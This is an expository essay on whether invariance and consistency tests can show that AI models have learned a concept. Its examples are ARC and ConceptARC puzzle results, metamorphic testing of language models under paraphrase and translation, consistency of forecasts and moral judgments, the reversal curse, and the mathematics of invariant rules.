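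Some specialised solvers use exact variations to improve their scores. The solver in *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (2026) typically works with 40 to 80 rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of each puzzle, because a puzzle that looks complicated in one version can be trivial in another. An equivariant solver would gain nothing from the extra versions. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) describes a small solver that takes a majority vote over 1,000 versions. Like KataGo's averaging, the vote makes a rotation test a poor guide to what the network has learned.

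In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) tested their company's small model on swapping two colours in a three-by-three pattern. When the patterns differed only in their colours, the model got all 24 test grids right. In each of two other sets, where the arrangement also varied, it got one of 24 right. A tester who only permuted colours would have concluded that the model could swap two colours.

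### Right answers by other rules

Odouard and Mitchell (2022) introduced the idea of testing one concept through many puzzles in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*. They tested a program that had come second in an ARC competition. It had solved one puzzle about the topmost stripe and another about moving objects to a boundary. They wrote new puzzles about the same two concepts, and the program solved 4 of 14 about top and bottom and 1 of 12 about boundaries.

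*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) extended this to 16 concepts, with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, or 480 grids in all. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people, who got 73% of the grids right. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 did far worse. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had caught up with people on grids given as digits.

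A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it, so Beger and colleagues asked three models to state their rule along with their answer. People then judged whether each rule was the intended one, another rule that fitted the examples, or wrong. The researchers compared the results with rules that human solvers had written in the original study. The last four columns of the table are shares of the correct grids.

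| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Another rule that fits | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Leaving out the rules that nobody could classify raises the human figure to 9%. People also saw coloured pictures instead of digits, so they could not use patterns in the numbers.

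The models did use such patterns. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers, sort them, and take the second smallest, which gave the right answer. Permuting the colours would probably expose this rule, because it would change the order of the numbers.

Another of Claude's rules would still work after any rotation or recolouring of the grid. The puzzle asks for the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, and Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Shapes lower in the stack have more of their area covered, so the rule fitted the examples. It would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, but it is a shortcut in the usual sense, because a thin shape on top of the stack could make it fail.

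Gemini's rule for an inside-and-outside puzzle less clearly deserves the same name. Gemini treated a black region as outside if it connected to the edge of the grid. This is close to how a mathematician would define the outside of a closed curve, and it works for frames of any shape, size or colour, but the researchers list it as a substitute for the concept of containment. So a rule can capture the concept even if it isn't the one the researchers intended. The 27% includes rules like this as well as accidents of numbering.

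The stated rules are reasonable evidence of how the models reached their answers, since the grid matched the rule in more than 90% of cases. They are less reliable as evidence of what a model has learned. When each model tried 48 test grids three times, its three rules fell into the same category for only about 55% of the grids.

Scores can also underestimate a model. When o3 received pictures and could run its own code, it got 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often misread the size of the grid or the position of an object, and then applied a sound rule to its misreading of the grid.

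### Ten grids for every rule

With three test grids per puzzle, a lucky rule can easily pass. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that generates as many grids as a tester wants. It assembles each puzzle from three parts:

- The layout determines what is in the input grid, such as a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells around and inside it.
- The selector picks out the objects to change, such as those inside the rectangle.
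- The action changes them, for example by turning them green.

Replacing the selector with "objects above the rectangle" produces a puzzle about above and below instead. The researchers generated 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three example pairs and ten test grids. A reviewer found that 6.2% of the puzzles were inconsistent or ambiguous, and the researchers corrected them. The reviewer also identified the intended concept in 97% of cases.

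The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%.

If the model had the same 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right on about 1% of puzzles. If it either had the rule for a puzzle or didn't, it would get all ten right on 63.5% of puzzles and none on the rest. The actual result lies between these extremes. On 70% of the puzzles, the model got some grids right and others wrong, averaging nearly six right out of ten.

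The model answered each test grid separately, so it had to work out the rule again every time. It may have found different rules on different attempts, or a rule that covered only some of the grids. It may also have found the right rule but drawn the answer incorrectly. A solver that always found the right rule but drew one grid in 20 incorrectly would get all ten right on only 60% of puzzles, but errors that rare can't explain a score of 23%.

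A second experiment suggests that at least one system learned incomplete rules. The researchers trained VARC, a small network, only on the example pairs from these puzzles. With three pairs per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the test grids overall, and all ten test grids on 2% of puzzles. With 24 pairs, those figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%. Language models start with far more general knowledge, so they may not need as many examples.

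Engdahl and colleagues tested how far their model could extend the idea of "inside". Their examples showed frames nested up to three deep, and the model had to recolour only the cells inside every frame. It was almost always right up to a depth of four, but at five it got 29 of 36 grids right. Most of the wrong answers contained a single mistake about whether something was inside. In a follow-up with 24 grids of depth five, adding one depth-five example raised the number of correct answers from 19 to all 24. By the working definition, the model had the concept of containment to a high degree, but not for nesting much deeper than it had just seen.

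Changing the size of the grid can also cause failures. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained small models on small grids and tested them on large ones, and vice versa. Accuracy fell sharply even though the rules were the same.

### Stronger models and other uses of a rule

These results don't describe the best current systems, because Mondorf and colleagues left out proprietary models so that others could reproduce their work. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) note in *PotARCin* that the strongest models now score so highly on the original ARC that they have almost exhausted it as a test. But ARC puzzles normally have only one or two test grids, so these scores don't measure consistency across ten.

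Beger, Yi and Mitchell also provide the closest evidence on how consistent strong proprietary models are in using a rule. They took 400 of the original ARC puzzles and asked five models to use each puzzle's rule in five ways: write it as a program, judge whether new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in their usual form, but passed all five other tests on only 47%, 58% and 38% of the puzzles, respectively. On 50 newly written puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

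Some of this drop comes from unreliability rather than the variety of the tests. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and repeated the questions. Asking five different kinds of question once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking one kind five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. They then changed the grids as well, giving the model ten new sets of questions per puzzle. It passed 70% of the sets but failed at least one on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

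They also report that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right and its answer to another question was wrong, the program was consistent with the answer only 21% of the time. The model did contradict itself in the other cases, but the figure was almost certain to be low, because a correct program should reject a wrong answer. The model also answered each question in a new conversation, without seeing its program, so it may have worked out a different rule the second time.

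### Puzzles grouped by operation

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the networks' internal states. Their method compares different puzzles, whereas the equivariance measures for image classifiers compare two versions of one image. They recorded Qwen's internal state just after it had processed the three example pairs, and averaged this over eight sets of examples for the same rule. Then they took a puzzle, a second one with the same action and a third with a different action, and checked whether the first puzzle's averaged state was closer to the second's than to the third's. By chance, this would happen half the time. They did the same for concepts, layouts and selectors.

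| Shared property | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Puzzles that recolour objects tended to be close together even when they belonged to different concepts, and so did puzzles that move or remove objects. Visual similarity doesn't seem to be the main reason, because Qwen's figure for actions fell by less than two points when the researchers compared only puzzles with similar-looking grids.

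Nothing in the puzzles makes grouping by selector more correct than grouping by action, since "recolour what is inside" has as much in common with "recolour what is above" as with "remove what is inside". Grouping by action is also useful to a network that has to produce the output grid. The concept in a containment puzzle lies mostly in the selector, which had the weakest influence on the grouping, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models have learned "recolour" and "move" without learning "inside".

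There is also some direct evidence that the networks distinguish inside from outside. Within VARC's group of puzzles about extending the edges of objects, puzzles about objects inside a region formed a separate cluster from puzzles about objects outside one. The distance measure could also understate such distinctions, because it combines thousands of numbers, so a concept that affects only a few of them would barely change the total.

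The grouping by action therefore seems a reasonable way to organise the puzzles, and it is poor evidence that the concept is missing. It also doesn't prove that the models use either kind of information to solve the puzzles. Testing that would require changing their internal states and seeing whether the answers change. Qwen's behaviour is more informative, because it got 58% of the inside-and-outside grids right, so it could often apply the concept, but not dependably.

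## Language models under rewording, reordering and translation

Paraphrases don't form an exact symmetry group, because rewording a text can change its meaning and may not be reversible. Swapping two colours in a grid puzzle preserves the puzzle exactly, and swapping them again restores the original, but translating a paragraph into German and back may produce a different paragraph. Small shifts in meaning also add up, so the last of ten successive paraphrases can mean something the first didn't, even if each means almost the same as the one before it. The nearest thing a text has to an orbit is therefore a loose collection of texts that someone judges to be equivalent.

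Whether a change to the text should affect the output depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label, but if the program instead rates reviews from 0 to 10, the rating should rise. Similarly, shuffling sentences is usually harmless in a list of facts but not in a recipe, where the steps must be followed in order.

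Much of this testing follows CheckList, a method Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. Its invariance tests make a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. Its directional tests make a change that should move the answer in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make a program rate the tweet as more positive. Directional tests that require the answer to move also detect programs that ignore their input.

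### Half a million pairs of texts

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for text. They implemented 36 of them and tested three models that are now out of date (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2) on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. Over about 560,000 tests, GPT-4 broke the metamorphic relation being tested 14% of the time, Llama 18% and Hermes 21%.

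| Change to the text | What the answer should do | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change the capital letters | Stay the same | 10% |
| Add spaces | Stay the same | 12% |
| Shuffle the sentences | Stay the same | 14% |
| Translate into another language and back | Stay the same | 16% |
| Paraphrase | Stay the same | 17% |
| Remove the key words | Change | 39% |
| Swap the two names in a one-way relation, such as parent and child | Become the opposite relation | 80% |

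The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers didn't apply every change to every task.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe one failure in detail in *LLMORPH*. They gave GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked which geological features glaciers form. They told it to use only that sentence, and to answer "unknown" if the sentence didn't contain the answer. It answered "unknown" at first, but "cirque" after the researchers added some spaces. They count "cirque" as the mistake because, they say, cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. Glaciers do carve cirques, so the answer is true, but the model couldn't have got it from the sentence. The extra spaces seem to have affected whether it followed the instruction.

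The four datasets came with correct answers, so the researchers could also check how many errors the relations missed. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10% it was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations caught only about a quarter of the wrong answers. A model that gets a question wrong often makes the same mistake on the reworded version.

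### False alarms

The researchers checked more than 900 of the violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. The rest were false alarms, most often because the alteration had changed the text too much or too little. One program that imitated spelling mistakes, for example, changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Other false alarms arose when the software compared the meanings of two answers. It sometimes treated "unknown" and a longer reply to the same effect as different. It also counted "son" and "successor" as contradictory answers about the relation between Charles I and Charles II, although both were right.

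The 62% doesn't apply to the violations as a whole, because the sample weighted every combination of model, task and relation equally. Cho and colleagues found false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. One reason is that a relation between texts, unlike one in arithmetic, is only a guideline that someone has to put into practice.

Giving less weight to heavily altered texts can reduce false alarms. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, multiply the failure rate by a measure of how similar the altered texts are to the originals. In their illustration, deleting many letters turns "Nothing - All good for purpose" into "Nohin! - All od fr purpe". Such texts have a failure rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11, so their weighted rate is 0.07. Milder typing errors have a failure rate of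 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87, which gives 0.29. This deals with garbled text, but similarity is a poor guide to meaning, since "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by only one word.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, check the meaning more directly. A separate language model estimates the probability that the original text x implies the altered text x′, and the probability that x′ implies x. The score is the lower of the two:

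min(P(x implies x′), P(x′ implies x)).

One check tests whether the original and altered texts imply each other. "The film was long and dull" implies "The film was long", so testing only whether the original implies the altered text would miss that the alteration had removed the criticism. A second check rejects altered texts that are much less natural than the originals.

They applied this to small models trained for a single task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In one case, they deleted the word that most influenced the model's classification. The classification changed for 17.57% of the altered reviews, but the failure rate after the two checks was 1.71%.

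That drop probably overstates the number of false alarms. People judged a sample of altered texts from all the methods and found that the original label still fit 95% of those that passed the meaning check, but also 66 of the 108 that failed it. Of the texts with a deleted word, people thought that 74% kept the label and only 44% read naturally, so the checks discarded many texts for being clumsy. Whether a model should handle clumsy text depends on who will be writing to it.

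The meaning check can also be too lenient. It accepts any score above 0.08, so it accepts one of the researchers' own examples, which scores 0.65 but changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". A model may be right to classify those two versions of the review differently. A tester who relies on a model to judge equivalence is exposed to that model's mistakes, as with the Go engine that judged which stones were pointless.

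### Separating wording from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can contradict itself even when nobody changes the question. Suppose it answers "yes" to a question with probability p and to a paraphrase with probability q. If the tester asks each once, the answers differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If p and q are both 0.9, this is 18%, although the wording makes no difference at all.

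To find out how much disagreement to expect by chance, the tester has to ask the same question more than once. Two answers to the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the paraphrase differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these from the disagreement between the two versions leaves

(p − q)²,

which is zero only when the wording has no effect on the probability. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the two versions disagree 42% of the time. Repeated runs disagree 18% of the time on the original and 48% on the paraphrase, or 33% on average, which leaves 9 percentage points for the wording.

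Cho and colleagues ran each of their 99,099 violations nine more times. The relation failed in at least six of the ten runs for 62% of the violations, and in all ten for 28%. The 62% is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a model answered yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, half of its violations would also recur in at least six of ten runs. But only one in 512 would recur in all ten, so coin-flipping can't explain the 28%.

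A violation can recur in every run without being a fault. Among violations where the alteration had wrongly changed the text's meaning, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. That makes sense, because a model that interprets both texts correctly will consistently give different answers when their meanings differ. Repeated runs can rule out chance, but someone still has to read the texts to check that the alteration preserved the meaning.

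### Mathematics with new words and new numbers

A program can change the numbers in a word problem and calculate the new answer, so the tester has an answer key for every version. The best-known early test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered the models' performance more than changing the names, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered it most, by up to 65%. When a problem about picking kiwis included the remark that five were smaller than average, some models subtracted five from the total. Those models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

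In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used much harder problems, 100 of them from American mathematics competitions, to study what changes during post-training, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into one that can, for example, reason through a problem. They wrote three paraphrases of each problem and gave the model 16 tries at each paraphrase. A paraphrase counted as solved if at least one answer was right.

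| Model | Stage | All three paraphrases solved | At least one solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before post-training | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | After the researchers' own post-training | 58% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B | Version released by its developer | 84% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Before post-training | 5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | After the researchers' own post-training | 21% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Version released by its developer | 20% | 45% |

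Qwen3-4B's developer trained it to imitate larger models, partly by having them correct its attempts. Before post-training, the model failed on about half of the problems it could solve when they were worded differently. In the released version, it failed on only 6%. DeepSeek-Math's developer used reinforcement learning, and for more than half of the problems the released version could solve, success still depended on the wording. The comparison puts DeepSeek-Math at some disadvantage because its answers were limited to a quarter of the length.

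These figures also need a baseline for chance. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, whatever the wording. It will solve a given paraphrase within 16 tries with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. It will solve all three paraphrases 18% of the time and at least one 91% of the time, so it will look extremely sensitive to wording when it is only bad at the problem. If its chance per try rises to 30%, it will solve all three 99% of the time. Better problem-solving alone could therefore produce the pattern in the table.

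The researchers also gave each model 48 tries at every problem in its original wording, in three batches of 16. They report that Qwen3 improved in the same way. Most of its gain on paraphrases may therefore be a gain in reliability on any wording, including the original. Qwen3 showed the same pattern when they rearranged the digits in the problems, which changes the answer but not the reasoning. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just recalling answers from its training data.

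Translation had a larger effect. Post-training mostly on English solutions raised the models' scores in all eight other languages tested, by 4 to 49 percentage points, so much of what they learned in English carried over. But the released models still scored 10 to 24 points lower in Swahili than in the next-worst language. Some of that gap could come from the translations, whose quality varied. By the working definition, these models can partly track a mathematical problem across wordings and languages, and how well they do so depends heavily on how much of the language they learned.

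### Forecasts that have to fit together

Rewording requires two answers to be equal, but the answers to different questions can also constrain each other. Fluri and colleagues applied the framework from their chess experiments to forecasts, which nobody can mark until the events have happened. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 questions of four kinds:

- The probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't must add up to 1. One pair asked whether women would hold more than half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and whether they would hold half or fewer.
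- Paraphrases of a question must get the same probability.
- Some quantities can move in only one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Everest can't fall, and the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower.
- Probabilities must obey Bayes' rule, P(A | B)·P(B) = P(B | A)·P(A), where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B happens. Both sides are the probability that A and B both happen.

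They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor except on Bayes' rule, and the researchers suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. The scoring accounts for part of the difference between Bayes' rule and the other checks. For an event and its opposite, a strong violation means the probabilities miss their target by more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 is enough. If a model says that A and B each have a 50% chance, that A has a 60% chance given B, and that B has a 50% chance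 given A, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.25. This counts as a strong violation, although raising the last estimate to 60% would make the two sides equal.

The paraphrase check compares the answers to four wordings of each question and takes the largest difference. Answers can also differ by chance, so the researchers asked a single wording four times as a matched baseline. Chance explained less than 20% of the strong violations.

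The researchers then tried to improve consistency by instructing GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations between answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to only five more questions, so the instruction may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it improved consistency on these other checks.

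### Bail and human rights

The bail experiment used a directional test. The researchers took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten altered versions of each, changing only the criminal history to make it clearly better or worse. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a version with a worse criminal history. The researchers think the rate was low because each record had only a few entries, which a model can handle with a simple rule.

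They also tested a small model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed its prediction. But when they paraphrased the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions. An average over random paraphrases would have hidden this weakness. The imbalance suggests the paraphrases pushed the model towards "violation", since random errors would probably have affected both kinds of prediction.

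### Facts that work in one direction

If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

Parents of celebrities appear in far fewer texts than their children do, so this comparison alone can't show why the reverse question is harder. The researchers therefore trained models on invented facts about fictional people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description first, GPT-3 could give the name for 97% of the descriptions but almost never the description for a name.

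The same researchers found that models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. A model that can't recall Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son will usually answer correctly if the prompt includes the sentence naming her as his mother. The failure therefore shows that the model can't always retrieve a learned fact when the question reverses it. It isn't good evidence that the model lacks the concept of a mother or hasn't learned that the relation runs both ways. A tester who never put the fact in the prompt would have mistaken this recall problem for a missing concept.

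The 80% failure rate for swapped names in the study by Cho and colleagues seems to contradict this, because the models there had the text in front of them, but it is weak evidence that models can't reverse a relation they have just read. Asking for "the relation between" two people doesn't specify whose relation to the other is wanted. If one person is the other's father, both "father" and "son" are reasonable answers to either order of names. The researchers list the name-swapping test among those with few false alarms, but they also warn that their software may misjudge valid answers in this task.

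### The same verdict in English and German

*Alignment from equivariance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using equivariance to state moral rules for AI systems. For example, if someone asks a model what to do about a colleague who has embezzled money, and then asks again with a different name, the model should give the same advice with the name changed. If it doesn't, it has broken the rule.

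The post also gives a case where swapping a name might not be neutral. Suppose a stranger attacks a man called Ahmed, or a man called Colin. The same law should apply to both if their situations turn out to be identical, but there is a case for asking different questions first, probably because the attack on Ahmed may have been racist, which would make it a more serious crime in many countries. The verdict should therefore be invariant to the name once the facts are known, but the investigation needn't be. In a plainer example from medicine, a doctor prescribing the acne drug isotretinoin has to consider whether the patient could become pregnant. Replacing "woman" with "man" in the question should therefore change the advice, and a test that required the same answer would reward a mistake.

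Names are at least easy to swap. Most moral questions can be worded in countless ways, and a small change of wording can alter a model's internal state in ways that nobody can read. A related proposal on LessWrong, language equivariance, tries to get past the wording to what the model means:

1. Ask the model a yes-or-no question in English, such as "Should I report my colleague?"
2. Have the model translate the question into German.
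3. Ask the German question and check whether "yes" has become "ja", or "no" has become "nein".

For longer answers, the model also judges whether its English and German replies are translations of each other. The idea is that if the verdicts agree over many questions, they express something that doesn't depend on the words of either language.

The same model translates, answers and judges in this test, so a mistranslation can look like a change of moral opinion, and lenient judging can hide a real change. An independent translator would remove the first problem, and a judge who speaks both languages could deal with the second.

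Models from a few years ago often gave different moral judgments in different languages. In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language We Prompt Them in* (2024), Utkarsh Agarwal and colleagues gave three models dilemmas in six languages. GPT-4 was the most consistent, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 showed marked biases outside English. People's judgments can also change with the language. Albert Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. Few would conclude that those people had no moral concepts, so a model's failure on this test shouldn't be taken as proof that it has none.

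Passing the test may also mean less than hoped. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung and colleagues asked models about moral dilemmas and varied whether "yes" meant acting or not acting. Most of the models leaned towards "no" however the question was put, so their advice flipped with the wording. People didn't show this bias. Comparing models with and without fine-tuning suggested that the bias came from training them as chatbots.

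Here is what could happen if such a model took the language test:

| Question | Answer in English | Answer in German |
|---|---|---|
| Should I report my colleague? | No | Nein |
| Should I keep quiet about my colleague? | No | Nein |

Both rows pass, yet they give contradictory advice. The preference for "no" persists under translation as well as a moral conviction would. Asking all four questions would reveal this preference, as the controls in the conservation tests revealed models that always answered "the same".

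Asking all four questions would still not reveal other biases. If a model had learned from its English training data to distrust some group, it might give the same unfair verdict in both languages and both wordings. The mathematics results make this plausible, since training mostly in English changed the models' performance in every other language. One model's English and German answers are therefore not independent. Agreement between them is still evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on particular English words, but it can't show whether the model is responding to an action's wrongness or to something that usually accompanies it, such as illegality.

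### Do models judge their own use of a concept consistently?

The same worry applies when a model checks its own work, which many automated systems now rely on. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, applied a concept the same way when producing something and when judging it. The tests covered 491 concepts, from Bayes' rule to heart attacks.

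In one of the twelve tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve it. In others, the model gives an example of a concept or lists its properties, then judges whether its answer is correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, including that it was clearly marked and strategically important. When the researchers showed it the same list, it denied that the line had all of those attributes.

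Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so the researchers adjusted the scores. If C is the share of consistent results and c is the share expected by chance, the adjusted score is

(C − c) / (1 − c),

which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect consistency. Averaged over the models, the score was 0.89 for giving a valid example and recognising it, but only 0.40 for the "None of the above" test. A failure there could mean that the model wrote a faulty question or that it failed to solve a good one. The researchers also repeated 200 of the tests five times each. On average, 92% of the runs agreed with the most common result, so chance accounts for some of the inconsistency but probably not most of it.

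They then compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in medical knowledge. In their statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect consistency roughly triples the odds of repeating a mistake.

This relationship comes from comparing only ten models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were not the ones on which it made more mistakes. Leaving out one test, in which a model produces a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it, also weakened the relationship substantially. That test resembles a common mistake in the medical set, where a model gives roughly the right advice but omits a warning or doesn't explain when to seek urgent help. A model that then approves its own advice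 is consistent, but the advice is still incomplete.

Some models may also score well because they tend to approve whatever they are shown. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from a stable grasp of the concept. Asking each model to judge flawed examples written by someone else, alongside its own, would help tell the two apart.

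## What passing and failing these tests can show

A model can pass an invariance test without having learned the concept. As extreme examples, a model that approves every answer looks perfectly consistent, and so does a classifier that gives every image the same label.

### Every rule defined on orbits passes

Write M(x) for the orbit of an input x. A function f is invariant exactly when f(x) = k(M(x)) for some function k, which means that its output depends only on the orbit. The proof takes two lines:

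1. If f(x) = k(M(x)), then f(g·x) = k(M(g·x)) = k(M(x)) = f(x), because x and g·x are in the same orbit.
2. If f is invariant, it has a single value on each orbit, so k can be the function that assigns each orbit that value.

Statisticians call M a maximal invariant. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) defines the term, and *On the Limits of Topological Data Analysis for Statistical Inference* (2020) states the result in this form. The proof doesn't restrict k, so a rule could toss a coin once for each orbit to choose its output and still pass every test that uses those transformations.

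In tic-tac-toe, we can count the rules that pass. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotated and reflected versions count as one. Counting the positions with each number of marks confirms the first figure. For example, three Xs and three Os can be placed in 1,680 ways, but in 160 of them X already has a line, so the game would have ended before O's last move. That leaves 1,520. The counts for zero to nine marks are 1, 9, 72, 252, 756, 1,260, 1,520, 1,140, 390 and 78, which add up to 5,478.

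The second figure follows from Burnside's lemma, by which the number of orbits is the average number of positions that each symmetry leaves unchanged.

| Symmetry | Positions it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,478 |
| Two quarter turns | 6 each |
| Half turn | 42 |
| Left-right and top-bottom mirrors | 136 each |
| Two diagonal mirrors | 158 each |

The total for all eight symmetries is 6,120, and dividing by eight gives 765.

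Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions, which fall into 765 orbits. An invariant yes-or-no rule can give either answer for each orbit, so 2⁷⁶⁵ rules pass, or about 10²³⁰. They include "X is threatening to win", "O holds the centre" and "X has more corners than O". The test does exclude most of the 2⁵⁴⁷⁸ possible rules, and it reduces the number of answers to check from 5,478 to 765. A tester could then find out whether a passing rule is right on every board by looking up the right answer for one board in each orbit, but nobody can do that for chess or photographs.

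A policy can also choose its moves equivariantly and still play badly. When X holds cells 1 and 2 and O holds the centre, O has six empty cells to choose from. A policy that picks any one of them and plays the matching cell in all eight rotated and reflected versions of the board is equivariant on those boards, but five of the six choices lose.

Two sensible concepts can also share every invariance that a test checks. Sliding, turning or flipping a shape changes neither its area nor its perimeter, so a test that uses only those movements can't show which one a system measures. Cutting a 4-by-4 square in half and putting the halves end to end makes a 2-by-8 rectangle, which keeps the area at 16 but raises the perimeter from 16 to 20. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick as saying that to understand something, we need to know which transformations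 change it as well as which ones don't.

### Green, grue and gavagai

Philosophers knew this problem long before anyone tested neural networks. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. If that date is still in the future, every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for emeralds first observed after it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that learning from examples requires distinguishing predicates that support predictions from ones that don't.

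W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) gives a different example, in which a linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is present whenever the other is.

A tester should treat the grue and rabbit cases differently. "Green" and "grue" eventually apply to different things, so a further test could separate them, just as the ring-shaped groups in Go exposed a rule that had worked in ordinary games. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are always present together. If two rules give the same output for every possible input, no test of behaviour can separate them, but the difference also has no effect on what the system does.

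The usual reply to Goodman is that green is simpler. Simplicity does exclude most of the 2⁷⁶⁵ rules, because there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 100 bits. Nearly all the rules that pass are therefore no easier to describe than a long list of answers, while "two Xs and a gap in one line" is short. Freeborn uses a similar measure to separate learning from memorising. If L is the length of a description in bits, D is the data and H is the rule, the rule captures something only if

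L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

that is, if stating the rule and then whatever it leaves unexplained takes less space than listing the data.

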